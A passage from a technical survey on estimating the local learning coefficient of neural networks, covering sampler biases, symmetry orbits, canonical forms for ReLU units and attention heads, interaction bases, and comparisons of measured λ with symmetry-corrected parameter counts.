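If the loss near w* is quadratic, each direction contributes separately. In a direction of curvature h, the samples have variance 1/(nβh + γ), so the average rise in loss is h/2 times that variance. Multiplying by nβ gives the direction's contribution to the estimate:

nβh / (2(nβh + γ)).

The values for nβ = 1,000 are as follows.

| Curvature h | Estimate, γ = 100 | Estimate, γ = 10 | Contribution to λ |
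|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 1/2 |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 1/2 |
| 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1/2 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An exactly flat direction correctly contributes nothing to the estimate, but the estimator also underestimates the contribution of weakly curved directions. A low estimate therefore does not prove exact degeneracy. For example, 900,000 directions of curvature 0.001 would add 450,000 to λ but only about 4,500 to the estimate at γ = 100. Lowering γ or raising nβ can help distinguish the two cases, because it increases the contribution of weakly curved directions but leaves that of flat ones at zero.

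The penalty also shrinks the contribution of higher-order directions. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a direction with loss x⁴ contributes about 0.10 instead of 1/4, the same as a quadratic direction with curvature 0.024.

A short chain has a similar effect to a strong penalty. After k small steps from w*, the contribution of a quadratic direction is the value above times

1 − exp(−εk(nβh + γ)).

For ResNet-18, Lau and colleagues used ε = 2 × 10⁻⁷, 3,000 steps and γ = 1. With CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and ignoring the noise from small batches, a direction of curvature 0.25 would contribute only 0.25 to the estimate, and one of curvature 0.01 about 0.014. If only the penalty limited them, both would contribute about 0.49 or more. Chain length therefore has much more influence than γ on which weak directions count. Lau and colleagues say they cannot calibrate these estimates, because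 the true values are unknown, and recommend comparing only estimates from similar setups.

When the multiplicity m is above 1, the estimate converges extremely slowly. The preprint *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (Cai, 2026) calculates the exact average of the estimate for the loss u²v², which has λ = 1/2 and m = 2 at the origin. With nβ = 10,000 and γ = 1/4, perfect sampling would give 0.43. By the same formula, reaching 0.49 would take an nβ of about 10⁴¹.

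No one has yet proved that the estimator converges to the local learning coefficient, either. A Gaussian penalty never completely excludes distant weights, so if γ stays fixed while n grows, minima elsewhere that are more degenerate eventually dominate the average. For example, the loss a⁴b² has λ = 1/2 at (1, 0) and 1/4 at the origin. With γ = 10, the origin begins to dominate when nβ reaches about 10⁷, and this threshold grows roughly like e^(2γ). Lau and colleagues conjecture that the estimator converges to the local value under certain conditions on γ, which they have not determined.

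### Different estimates on the same orbit

The true λ is the same everywhere on a symmetry orbit, but the penalty and the noise depend on Euclidean distances in weight space. Reordering units, flipping signs and rotating the weights preserve these distances, so they do not change the estimate, apart from sampling error. Rescaling and other changes of basis that stretch the weights can change the estimate.

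As an example, the table compares two minima of the two-weight network with excess loss ½(ab − 1)². Both lie on the same branch of the hyperbola ab = 1, with nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100. The last column gives the step size at which the chain becomes unstable.

| Minimum | Curvature | Estimate, very small steps | Estimate, ε = 0.00002 | Stability limit for ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.0019 |
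| (10, 0.1) | 100.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00004 |

Both minima have λ = 1/2. The penalty causes the small difference in the third column. The doubling in the fourth column comes from the finite step size, which divides the contribution of a quadratic direction by 1 − ε(nβh + γ)/4. Smaller steps remove this error, but the chain then needs about 50 times as many steps as at (1, 1) to travel equally far along the orbit.

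Two networks trained in different ways can learn the same function and have the same λ but give different estimates of λ, because weight decay, gradient noise and Adam move the weights to different points on an orbit.

### The rescaling test

Lau and colleagues took a small ReLU network, divided one layer's weights and biases by α, and multiplied the next layer's weights by α. The estimated learning coefficient stayed the same, to within sampling error, as α varied over eight orders of magnitude.

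However, they did not use the ordinary sampler for this test, because rescaling would have forced it to take extremely small steps. They instead gave each layer its own step size, computed from the known α, a technique called preconditioning. A weight that is α times smaller has a gradient α times larger, so its step size has to be α² times smaller for the chain to follow the same path as before. (The papers print the factors the other way round.) With these step sizes and a negligible penalty, the new chain is a rescaled copy of the original. The test therefore confirms that invariance is achievable when one knows the rescaling, but it does not show that the standard estimator is invariant. Lau and colleagues note that in practice the sampler would have to learn the step sizes.

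The penalty needs a correction too. In the original coordinates, the same γ acts α² times more weakly on the first layer and α² times more strongly on the second. Furman and Lau's update formula does not include this correction, and neither paper gives the value of γ for this test.

### Tests on deep linear networks

Deep linear networks are the largest for which Aoyagi's formula gives an exact λ to compare estimates with. Furman and Lau generated random deep linear networks of six sizes. They sampled with γ = 1 and batches of 500 examples, and used only the last tenth of each chain.

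| Weights (order of magnitude) | Layers | Widths | Examples | Steps | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2–5 | 5–50 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 2–10 | 5–100 | 100,000 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 100,000 | 2–10 | 50–500 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 5–20 | 100–1,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 99 |
| 10 million | 2–20 | 500–2,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 93 |
| 100 million | 2–40 | 500–3,000 | 1,000,000 | 50,000 | 54 |

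The estimates followed the exact values closely at every size, both at the weights that generated the data and at minima that SGD found. Some runs failed because their chains diverged. Furman and Lau show the relative errors only in a plot, without stating an average or a maximum.

The comparison cannot show whether the estimator is off by a few percent, because the formula gives the global coefficient and the estimator measures a local one. Furman and Lau expected the two to be close but were not sure. They gave each weight matrix a 50% chance of having its rank reduced at random. This can produce, for example, two d × d matrices, one invertible and the other with rank d/2. The loss near these weights is quadratic in the d² entries of the product, so the local coefficient is d²/2. The global coefficient is 15d²/32, so a perfect local estimate would look 7% too high.

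The networks are also a favourable case for the estimator. The inputs ranged uniformly from −10 to 10, so even a single linear layer has a curvature of about 33 in every direction, and standard normal weights in wide layers usually increase this further. The estimator's penalty barely discounts directions with such large curvatures. It most strongly discounts those with small positive curvatures, which trained nonlinear networks have in large numbers.

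Estimates for nonlinear networks are harder to check. Furman and Lau compared SGLD with a slower sampler that uses the full data set and corrects its numerical errors. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 units, the two samplers' estimates agreed almost exactly for data sets of 100 to 100,000 examples. This suggests that small batches and finite steps caused little error in this network, but both samplers used the same penalty, so the comparison does not test for any bias it introduces. Furman and Lau acknowledge that accuracy on nonlinear networks will remain unknown until someone derives exact values.

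Hitchcock and Hoogland's *From Global to Local* compares several samplers on deep linear networks. SGLD with RMSProp, which adapts each weight's step size to the typical size of its gradient, performed best. RMSProp only partly corrects for rescaling. If rescaling makes a weight 100 times smaller, its gradient becomes 100 times larger and RMSProp makes its step size 100 times smaller, but full compensation would require a step size 10,000 times smaller.

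### Estimating λ from the variance of the loss

The estimator assumes that w* is a minimum, which is rarely true during training. If the loss near w* has a constant gradient g, the samples drift toward lower loss and the estimate becomes −(nβ)²|g|²/γ. With nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100, a gradient of length 0.01 gives an estimate of −1, and one of length 0.1 gives −100.

One remedy is to use the behavioral loss, which always has a minimum at the checkpoint. Its λ can differ from that of the training loss, however. Furman and Lau used it to estimate λ while training deep linear networks with five inputs and five outputs. The networks learned a linear map one rank at a time, and the estimate rose each time the training loss dropped.

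Another approach, which Toru Imai proposed in 2019, avoids the loss at w* altogether. Since the average excess loss is about λ/t, and its derivative with respect to t is minus the variance, λ is also approximately

(nβ)² Var[Lₙ(w)].

Adding a constant to the loss does not change this quantity. But when the loss is measured on small batches, differences between batches add variance, which the factor (nβ)² magnifies. To correct for this, Cai evaluates each sampled weight setting on several independent batches, uses the results to estimate the batch noise, and subtracts that estimate. Cai proves that this removes the bias from batch noise for any given chain, though it does not correct errors in the sampling itself.

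In a test on the loss u², for which λ = 1/2, with nβ = 10,000 and added noise, the uncorrected variance gave an estimate of 6.83 and the corrected variance gave 0.58. The exact value for a chain with the step size used is 0.55.

The variance method discounts weakly curved directions even more than the average-loss method. It follows from Cai's formulas that a direction of curvature h contributes

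½ (nβh / (nβh + γ))².

In the earlier example with γ = 100, the curvatures 1, 0.1 and 0.01 contribute 0.41, 0.125 and 0.004, respectively. A constant slope adds (nβ)²|g|²/γ instead of subtracting it.

Cai also followed five small ReLU networks during training on MNIST. The table gives the average results at three checkpoints.

| Pass through the data | Average-loss estimate | Uncorrected variance | Corrected variance |
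|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 559 | 228 |

Batch noise made up 77.5% of the uncorrected variance at pass 40 and hid the later rise. These variances are not estimates of λ, and Cai does not present them as such. At pass 40, the corrected variance ranged from 65 with the tightest penalty to 840 with the loosest. When Cai removed the part of the loss that was linear in the weights, the late rise appeared in only two of the five networks at the main setting.

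Comparing the two methods gives some indication of how strong the discounting is. For a quadratic loss at an exact minimum, they agree if every direction is either flat or strongly curved, and the variance method gives a lower value if some directions are in between. At pass 100, the variance method gave 61% of the other method's value. This fits a network with many partly discounted directions, although slow exploration by the chain could also lower the variance.

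### Reading degeneracy from the Fisher matrix

In *Dead Directions*, also a single-author preprint, Shirodkar replaces sampling with a measurement of the Fisher matrix F. Suppose that the excess loss grows like s^(2k) with the distance s from a minimum in the direction of a unit vector u. The network's function then changes like s^k and its derivative like s^(k−1). The Fisher matrix contains products of such derivatives, so

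uᵀFu is proportional to s^(2(k−1)).

The slope of uᵀFu on a log–log plot gives k, and the loss along that line alone has a learning coefficient of 1/(2k). For the network b(ax)^p at a = 0 and b = 1, moving a gives a slope of 2(p − 1). This means k = p, which gives the correct coefficient of 1/(2p). An ordinary quadratic direction has slope 0. Along a straight symmetry orbit, uᵀFu is exactly zero.

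The original method follows the weights as training approaches the minimum. It works only if the degenerate direction corresponds to the same coordinate in every layer and the optimiser respects the symmetry, which standard Adam does not. *Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026), a follow-up by the same author, removes both requirements. The new method uses a single checkpoint, constructs a candidate direction from the covariances of each layer's inputs and output gradients, and moves the weights artificially along it. In a transformer block with GELU activations, this gave k = 1.95, where theory predicts 2, while scanning along a single coordinate axis gave 1.26. In a trained five-layer linear network, the method gave the predicted value of 5.

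This method can give the wrong result when orbits are curved. In the two-weight network, a straight step from (1, 1) along the tangent to the orbit gives uᵀFu = s², which suggests k = 2, although the orbit is flat. Shirodkar therefore also considers the size of uᵀFu when classifying a direction. In this network, however, the size alone does not distinguish the tangent step from a step from the origin along the diagonal, because both give exactly s².

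The values for individual directions also don't determine λ on their own. Shirodkar adds these values when the directions are independent and takes the smallest when the corresponding sets of minima cross. At the origin of the two-weight network with target zero, the diagonal gives k = 2 and a coefficient of 1/4, but λ is 1/2 because low-loss weights are concentrated near the axes, away from the diagonal. Shirodkar regards posterior sampling as complementary because it gives a single estimate even where the crossings are too complicated to list.

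## Canonical forms and bases that remove degeneracy

Many measurements, including the sampling estimates of λ, depend on where training ended on a symmetry orbit. We can avoid this either by moving the weights to an agreed point on their orbit, called a canonical form, before measuring, or by using only quantities that are the same everywhere on the orbit.

### A canonical form for ReLU units

Suppose a unit has incoming weights (3, 4), bias 10 and outgoing weight 2. Its incoming weight vector has length 5. Dividing the incoming weights and bias by 5 and multiplying the outgoing weight by 5 gives incoming weights (0.6, 0.8), bias 2 and outgoing weight 10, without changing the function. Any rescaled copy of the unit gives the same values. *Deep Networks on Toroids* (2022) applies this layer by layer, starting with the first hidden layer, because changing one layer's outgoing weights changes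 the lengths of the next layer's incoming weight vectors.

*A Symmetry-Aware Exploration of Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors* sorts the units in each layer by their first weights to fix their order. Rescaling has to come before sorting because it changes those weights. The sort is exact but unstable. If two units have first weights of 0.500 and 0.501, a tiny change can reverse their order, giving two nearly identical networks very different canonical forms. *Geometric Flow Models over Neural Network Weights* (2025) instead aligns every network with one reference network, but the matching algorithms are approximate, so some permutation symmetry remains.

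For the softmax, *A Symmetry-Aware Exploration* fixes the sum of the last layer's biases, which removes only one of the shift symmetries. Removing the other 100 in the 784–100–10 classifier also requires fixing the sum of the weights leaving each hidden unit, for example at zero.

Canonical forms can also use conventions other than unit length. Pal and Rai (2026), in *Scale-Invariant Empirical-Bayes Laplace Approximation for ReLU Networks*, define a family of canonical forms that includes a balanced one, in which a unit's incoming and outgoing weight vectors have equal length. In a deep network, one layer's outgoing weights are the next layer's incoming weights, so Pal and Rai find the scales by iteration.

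Pal and Rai want to make a common approximation to the marginal likelihood independent of weight rescaling. Practitioners use this approximation to choose the precision (inverse variance) of a Gaussian prior. For the network c·ReLU(ax), when the sum of the squared inputs equals the noise variance, Pal and Rai's formula gives a precision of 0.41 at (a, c) = (1, 1) and 0.01 at (10, 0.1), although the function is the same. Converting the weights to a canonical form before applying the formula removes this difference, but the precision then depends on which canonical form is used. If ac = 4, the unit-length form (1, 4) gives 0.059 and the balanced form (2, 2) gives 0.12. Pal and Rai choose between canonical forms by maximising the approximate marginal likelihood.

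### A canonical form for an attention head

Let A and B be the d × k query and key matrices of a head. Their product ABᵀ has at most k nonzero singular values, as *SVD-Attention* (2026) notes. The balanced form takes three steps:

1. Compute the singular value decomposition ABᵀ = UΣVᵀ, with the singular values in decreasing order.
2. Keep the first k columns of U and V and the first k singular values.
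3. Replace A by UΣ^(1/2) and B by VΣ^(1/2).

For example, if A is diagonal with entries 4 and 1 and B is the identity, both become diagonal with entries 2 and 1. The same steps work for the value and output matrices.

Among all pairs with the same product, the balanced form has the smallest sum of squared weights. *Key and Value Weights Are Probably All You Need* (2025) remarks that weight decay partly deals with this freedom by favouring one representative of each class. But weight decay penalises (A, B) and (AQ, BQ) equally for any rotation Q, because rotations preserve length. For k = 64, that leaves 2,016 of the 4,096 symmetry directions. The singular value decomposition also removes these by making the columns of each matrix orthogonal.

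These steps need changes for some architectures. With rotary position encoding, one can fix only a scale and an angle for each pair of query and key coordinates. *Neural Compression over Equivalence Classes* (2026) describes the value–output step for query heads that share a value matrix. It also notes that rounding the new weights can slightly alter the results, even when the change of basis is algebraically exact.

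### Products that do not change along the orbit

The second approach uses quantities that are the same for every representative, so it doesn't have to choose one. For attention, these are the query–key and value–output products, which Theus and colleagues used to match heads. *Weight Scale Rebalancing* (2026) shows that, without biases, a head's weights affect the output only through these products.

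An invariant quantity can take more numbers to write down than the weights it is computed from. For d = 768 and k = 64, the query–key product has 589,824 entries, six times as many as the 98,304 weights in A and B, although only 94,208 of the entries are independent.

In a ReLU network, rescaling preserves the product of the weights along each path from input to output, but these products alone do not determine the function. For example, 2·ReLU(3x) and −2·ReLU(−3x) both have the product 6, but the first is zero for negative x and the second is zero for positive x. A complete description must also include the signs of the incoming weights.

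### Where the canonical form is not unique

If two singular values are equal, rotating the corresponding columns of A and B together gives another balanced form. If they are nearly equal, a small change in the weights can rotate the singular vectors a long way. Even when all the singular values differ, flipping the sign of the same column in both matrices gives another balanced form, so a head has 2^k of them unless a rule fixes the signs. The product ABᵀ has none of these ambiguities.

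Zero weights cause a different problem. If a unit's incoming weights are all zero, their length is zero and one cannot divide by it. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) includes the bias in the length, and sets the outgoing weights to zero if the length is still zero. If only the outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights can point in any direction, so the canonical forms fill a sphere unless one sets the incoming weights to zero too.

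Rescaling can reveal duplicate units. After rescaling, a unit with incoming weights (6, 8) and bias 20 has the same incoming weights and bias as the unit in the first example. Shifting outgoing weight from one to the other then gives a continuous family of canonical forms. Merging the two units and setting the spare one to zero makes the canonical form unique again.

All these repairs preserve the function but can move the weights to a different orbit, and so change the learning coefficient. When two tanh units compute the function of a single unit, merging the duplicates raises λ from 5/4 to 3/2. For the attention head with d = 4, k = 2 and a zero product, λ is 4 when B is zero and A has rank 2. The balanced form sets both matrices to zero, which lowers λ to 3.5. Measuring λ before making the repairs is therefore safer.

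### The interaction basis

A canonical form removes only generic symmetries, which account for about 1% of the parameters in a transformer with the same shape as GPT-2 small. Bushnaq and colleagues propose a change of basis, the interaction basis, that also removes some data-dependent degeneracy.

They start from the Hessian of the behavioral loss. To simplify it, they average the activations and the backpropagated gradients separately and ignore interactions between layers. They acknowledge that these are strong assumptions. Two Gram matrices (matrices of averaged products) then describe a layer with activations f and network outputs y:

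G = average of f fᵀ

M = average of Σₖ (∂yₖ/∂f)(∂yₖ/∂f)ᵀ

A zero eigenvalue of G corresponds to a direction in which the activations are always zero on the data. A zero eigenvalue of M corresponds to a direction with no first-order effect on the outputs. The method diagonalises both matrices:

1. Rotate the activations to the eigenvectors of G, drop the directions with eigenvalue zero, and rescale the others so that G becomes the identity.
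2. Compute M in these coordinates and rotate to its eigenvectors. The rotation leaves G unchanged.
3. Drop the directions in which M has eigenvalue zero, and multiply each remaining coordinate by the square root of its eigenvalue.

For example, suppose f₁ and f₂ are independent with mean zero and variance one, f₃ = f₁ + f₂, and the output is 3f₁ + f₂ − 2f₃, which equals f₁ − f₂. The eigenvalues of G are 3, 1 and 0, and the first two correspond to f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. The method drops the direction with eigenvalue 0, and also drops f₁ + f₂ because it is irrelevant to the output. The one remaining coordinate equals the output. Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses only the variance of the activations, would rank the irrelevant direction f₁ + f₂ first.

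The interaction basis does not depend on the layer's original basis. If an invertible matrix mixes the layer's activations and the next weight matrix undoes the mixing, the interaction basis stays the same up to reflections. Repeated eigenvalues of M also allow rotations, just as equal singular values do in an attention head.

Mixing synchronised units, which switch on for the same data, does not change the interaction basis, but the method does not use this freedom to drop any directions. Bushnaq and colleagues handle these units with a separate construction. It multiplies the activations of s synchronised units by the inverse of an s × s block of their incoming weights, which turns that block into the identity and so produces s² − s zero weights, one for each free direction beyond rescaling. Their proof moves the inverse matrix inside the ReLU. This is valid only if the units keep their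 original on–off pattern, because a new ReLU would set to zero any coordinate that is negative while the units are on.

### Tests on toy networks and language models

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, tested a less compute-intensive version that uses gradients with respect to the next layer instead of the final output. The procedure works backwards from the last layer. For deep linear networks, it makes the interactions between layers diagonal, so each coordinate affects only one coordinate in the next layer.

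They measured the strength of an interaction between two coordinates with integrated gradients, which average the gradient as the activations grow from zero to their actual values. They then removed interactions, weakest first, until performance fell below a threshold. A basis is sparser by this measure if it needs fewer interactions to stay above the threshold. The table compares the local interaction basis with PCA.

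| Network | Performance to maintain | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer for addition modulo 113 | 99.9% accuracy | Sparser across attention in all 5 models, across the feed-forward layer in 3 of 5 |
| CIFAR-10, two hidden layers of 60 units | Accuracy within 0.1 percentage points | Sparser in every layer of all 5 models |
| TinyStories-1M, a small language model | Loss increase below 0.1 | Sparser in all attention and feed-forward layers |
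| GPT-2 small | Loss increase below 0.1 | Slightly sparser in some early attention layers and most feed-forward layers |

The method worked as intended on the toy networks. In the middle layer of the five addition models, 14 of the leading PCA directions appeared to have no effect on later layers, compared with 3 in the new basis. In the CIFAR-10 networks, 25 interactions between each pair of layers were enough. In the new basis, one direction per layer carried most of the distinction between animals and vehicles, which PCA spread over several. Setting this direction to its average value for the correct category raised one network's accuracy from 47.6% to 54.6%. The network therefore uses the direction for this distinction, though some improvement was to be expected because the intervention uses the true labels.

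On language models, the benefits were small. In GPT-2 small, one could remove 80–95% of the interactions in either basis without raising the loss by more than 0.1. This threshold is loose, since a loss increase of 0.1 raises perplexity by about 10%. The new directions were no easier to interpret than those from PCA, and the researchers found no evidence of separate modules.

The researchers suspect that the method fails because it allows at most as many directions as a layer has dimensions. A language model may represent more features than that with overlapping directions, called superposition. Limited data may also have contributed, because the gradient step used only 500 text sequences for GPT-2 small, compared with 50,000 for TinyStories-1M. The researchers judged that even an improvement as large as the smaller model's would not have made GPT-2 small much easier to understand.

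### Decomposing the weights instead

Later methods avoid this limit by decomposing the weights themselves. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* writes a network's weight vector as a sum of components and trains them so that each has low rank and few are needed for any one input. *Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition* (Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey, 2025) looks for low-rank directions that can reconstruct the gradient of the difference between a network's outputs on two inputs.

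*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) tests which components are necessary by partly removing random combinations of the others. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead search for the most damaging combinations, and they decompose a language model with 67 million parameters. Each component is a rank-one matrix, and a weight matrix can have more components than rows or columns.

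These methods do not remove the symmetries. The components sum to the network's actual weights, so rescaling a unit changes the components. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* acknowledges that its measure of simplicity also depends on how a computation is spread across layers.

### The conjecture about invariant descriptions

Bushnaq and colleagues conjecture that a description that is fully invariant to reparametrisation needs 2λ(ε) parameters. In the limit of small ε, this holds in simple cases. For the full-rank attention head with d = 768 and k = 64, 2λ is 94,208, the number of independent entries in the query–key product. For the twenty-weight ReLU network, 2λ is 7, the number of values that determine the outputs on the data. In both cases, the solutions form a smooth surface and the loss is quadratic in the directions that leave it.

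At more degenerate weights, it is less clear which parameters are being counted. The network with two duplicate tanh units has an effective count of 2.5. The attention head with a zero product, d = 4 and k = 2 has a count of 7, but knowing that the product is zero fixes its function, and the products of typical nearby heads have 12 independent entries. These numbers are easier to interpret as bits, since λ is roughly the number of extra bits needed when the tolerance halves.

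For the conjecture to hold, "fully" must also be limited to a narrower kind of invariance, such as invariance to symmetries and to smooth changes of coordinates with smooth inverses. The models f(x) = θx and f(x) = w³x can represent the same functions. At the zero function, 2λ is 1 for the first and 1/3 for the second, so no description that depends only on the functions can match both counts.

Bushnaq and colleagues prove a weaker result for fully connected ReLU networks. Exactly dependent activations and exactly synchronised units reduce the effective parameter count, and for each such reduction the representation they construct has at least one missing interaction. This construction does not cover dependent gradients. The interaction basis does, but it does not cover synchronised units.

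The 2024 tests do not settle the conjecture either, because they count interactions without comparing the count with 2λ(ε). The two numbers can differ even in a small network. In the twenty-weight example, the local interaction basis keeps two directions in each layer. Apart from constants, there are at most four interactions before the hidden layer and two after it, for a total of six, but seven values determine the outputs. An interaction that passes through a ReLU can represent a nonlinear function, which may take more than one number to describe.

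## Measured learning coefficients against symmetry-corrected parameter counts

The learning coefficient λ is at most half the symmetry-corrected parameter count at any minimum where the symmetries act freely. How far λ falls below this bound depends on the weights and the data. λ and the bound are both known exactly for one small model, but for most trained networks λ has to be estimated by sampling.

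### A toy model with 18 parameters

*Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau et al., 2023) studies a network that compresses six features into two dimensions and then reconstructs them. Its output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b contains six biases, so it has 18 parameters. Each input has only one active feature, with a value between 0 and 1. Rotating all the columns of W together leaves WᵀW unchanged. This symmetry is one-dimensional, so half the symmetry-corrected parameter count is (18 − 1)/2 = 8.5.

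During training, the columns of W often form a regular polygon, with any unused columns at zero. The paper gives the loss and λ for three such arrangements:

| Arrangement | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |
| Pentagon, sixth bias equal to 1/12 | 0.06180 | 8.5 |
| Pentagon, sixth bias negative | 0.06874 | 7 |

In the last row, the negative bias keeps the sixth output at zero. Small changes to that bias or to the two weights in the sixth column do not affect the loss, so three more parameters are free and λ = (18 − 1 − 3)/2 = 7. If the bias is instead 1/12, the average value of the sixth feature, the sixth output is always on, so all three parameters affect the loss and λ is 8.5 again.

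The pentagon's three free parameters are free for different reasons. The bias is free for every input in the allowed range, so its degeneracy is parameter-specific. The degeneracy of the two weights is data-dependent, because they are free only if the sixth feature is never active together with another one, as is the case here. Otherwise, the weights would change the other feature's output.

The same count gives λ = (3k − 1)/2 for a polygon with k corners, where k is from five to eight, and negative biases on the unused features. Half the corrected parameter count is (3c − 1)/2 for c features. A pentagon therefore has λ = 7 even with eight features, when half the corrected count is 11.5.

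When training moves from a pentagon to a hexagon, the loss falls and λ rises, but the symmetry stays the same. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) observed a similar pattern in an agent that learned to find cheese on a grid. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top-left corner, where the cheese often was, and finally went straight to the cheese. At each transition, the estimated λ rose sharply and the regret (the shortfall from the best possible reward) fell. The generic symmetries of a fixed architecture cannot explain these increases in λ.

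### Estimates for larger networks

The table compares sampled estimates of the learning coefficient with half the symmetry-corrected parameter count. Figures marked with an asterisk were calculated from the published architectures and do not come from the papers.

| Network | Parameters | Orbit dimension | Half the corrected count | Estimated λ | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST classifier | 1,863,690 | 3,073* | 930,308.5* | about 1,000 | 0.1%* |
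| Small language model | 3,355,016 | about 33,000* | 1.66 million* | "a tiny fraction" of the parameter count | – |
| Modular addition, deep transformer | at least 262,144* | up to 2 per hidden unit* | at least 114,688* | 116.7 | at most 0.1%* |
| Modular addition, feed-forward layer only | 131,072* | 512* | 65,280* | 0.4 to 756 | up to 1.2%* |
| Modular addition, attention layer only | 65,536* | 8,192* | 28,672* | 146 to 634 | 0.5% to 2.2%* |

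The first two rows come from Lau and colleagues. The MNIST classifier has two hidden layers of 1,024 ReLU units, which give 2,048 rescalings and 1,025 softmax shifts. The sampler used a penalty strength γ of 100 and chains of 400 steps, with a step size of 10⁻⁵. The estimates varied little over 80 training runs. The language model has two attention layers and no feed-forward layers, and its orbit dimension in the table counts only the changes of basis inside its 16 heads. Its estimates were also very consistent across the ten training runs that Lau and colleagues plot. They used γ = 100 and 20 chains of 200 draws, with a step size of 0.001.

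The other rows come from Shirodkar's *Measuring Dead Directions*. The deep transformer has 16,384 hidden units in its feed-forward layers. Shirodkar labels it "d = 8" and defines d as the width, but other passages treat 8 as the number of layers. The lower bounds in the table assume a width of 8, which gives each hidden unit 16 weights. If 8 is the depth, the network is larger and the ratio is smaller.

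The last two rows are for a one-layer transformer of width 128, which Shirodkar trained with seven different optimisers. The sampler varied the weights of only one part of the network at a time. The counts assume no biases, a hidden layer four times as wide as the model, and full changes of basis in the attention heads.

Small differences between the rows mean little because the samplers had different settings. Shirodkar tuned the sampler for the deep transformer, then applied the same settings to a version with GELU activations, where the estimate was 157 ± 57 and the chains did not converge. Seven of the 18 checkpoints in a larger comparison gave negative or unconverged estimates even after separate tuning. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025), which also estimates λ for transformers, uses a sampler with adaptive step sizes, so its results are not directly comparable either.

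### The loss tolerance of an estimate

An estimate of λ equals nβ times the average rise in loss from the checkpoint to the sampled weights. For the MNIST classifier, n is 60,000 and the standard choice of β makes nβ about 5,450. An estimate of 1,000 therefore means an average rise of about 0.18, which is large for a network that misclassifies fewer than one training image in 10,000.

The estimator could not realistically have returned 930,308.5 in this experiment, whatever the true λ is, because the loss would have had to rise by about 170 on average. Guessing uniformly among the ten digits gives a loss of only 2.3, which corresponds to an estimate of about 12,600. Measuring a λ of 930,308.5 while keeping the average rise at 0.1 would take about 177 million images.

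The 0.1% in the table comes from comparing a limit at vanishing tolerance with a measurement at a tolerance of about 0.2. It is better evidence about the effective parameter count at that tolerance than about λ. The modular-addition estimates may have the same limitation. For seven deep transformers, Shirodkar obtained estimates from 42 to 151 with 960 validation sequences. With the standard β, these would correspond to rises in loss of 0.3 to 1.1, though Shirodkar calibrated β separately.

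### Degeneracy from special weights

The feed-forward estimate of 0.4 in the table is low because training had reduced the normalisation gain before that layer to 3 × 10⁻⁹ in that network, compared with 0.20 to 0.36 in the other networks. With a gain this small, the layer receives almost the same input for every token, so its weights have almost no effect on how the output varies.

Dead units explain much less of the gap in the deep transformers. In the seven models with usable estimates, Shirodkar counted between 17 and 721 dead directions, at most 4.4% of the number of hidden units. Removing 4.4% of the feed-forward weights would barely narrow a gap of 99.9%. However, the two models with the most dead directions had the lowest estimates, 42 and 77, compared with 100 to 151 for the others. In a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, Shirodkar found no dead units.

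If dead units were the only explanation for an estimated learning coefficient of 1,000, the MNIST classifier would have only two or three active units in each hidden layer. Half the corrected parameter count is about 800 for a network with two units per hidden layer and about 1,200 for one with three. It is hard to believe that so few units could classify more than 99.99% of the training images correctly.

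Changing the weights while keeping the architecture, data and function the same isolates parameter-specific degeneracy. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) does this for networks with three inputs and one output, using five weight settings that all give the zero function. In the last hidden layer, some units have zero incoming weights and the rest have zero outgoing weights. The paper compares the Hessian eigenvalues and the sampled estimate of λ at each setting.

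For the smallest network of this kind, one can work out what the estimates should be. Suppose it has a single hidden layer of five GELU units and no biases. It has 20 weights and no continuous generic symmetry, so half the corrected count is 10 at every setting. If the inputs vary in all directions and the nonzero outgoing weights are positive, a Taylor expansion gives:

| Units with zero incoming weights | Half the Hessian rank | λ |
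|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4.25 |

A unit with zero outgoing weight adds 1/2 to λ. The first unit with zero incoming weights adds 3/2, because changing those three weights adds a linear function of the inputs. Another such unit adds 3/4, because it adds no new linear functions, only three directions in which the loss grows at fourth order. From the second row of the table onwards, λ rises while the Hessian rank falls, so sorting these settings by rank alone would put them in the wrong order.

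A difference between two estimates could also come from sampling error. Hitchcock and Hoogland provide a control for this in deep linear networks, where they calculate the exact local coefficient at the most degenerate solutions and at generic ones. For a generic solution, they find a simpler set of matrices on the same symmetry orbit, which must have the same λ. A sampler that reproduces the known differences in linear networks is more credible on nonlinear networks, where nobody knows the exact values.

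### Degeneracy from the data

The number of training images limits how many independent directions in weight space can affect the training outputs. The softmax leaves nine independent numbers per image, so the MNIST classifier's predictions on 60,000 images contain at most 540,000 independent numbers. Away from exceptional weights, the learning coefficient of the behavioral loss on those images is therefore at most 270,000, or 29% of half the corrected count.

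Blank pixels contribute less. Fifty pixels that are black in every training image would leave 51,200 weights unconstrained, or 2.7% of the parameters. Neither effect is nearly large enough to explain an estimate of 1,000, although strong correlations between pixels could add many more directions that hardly matter at a coarse tolerance.

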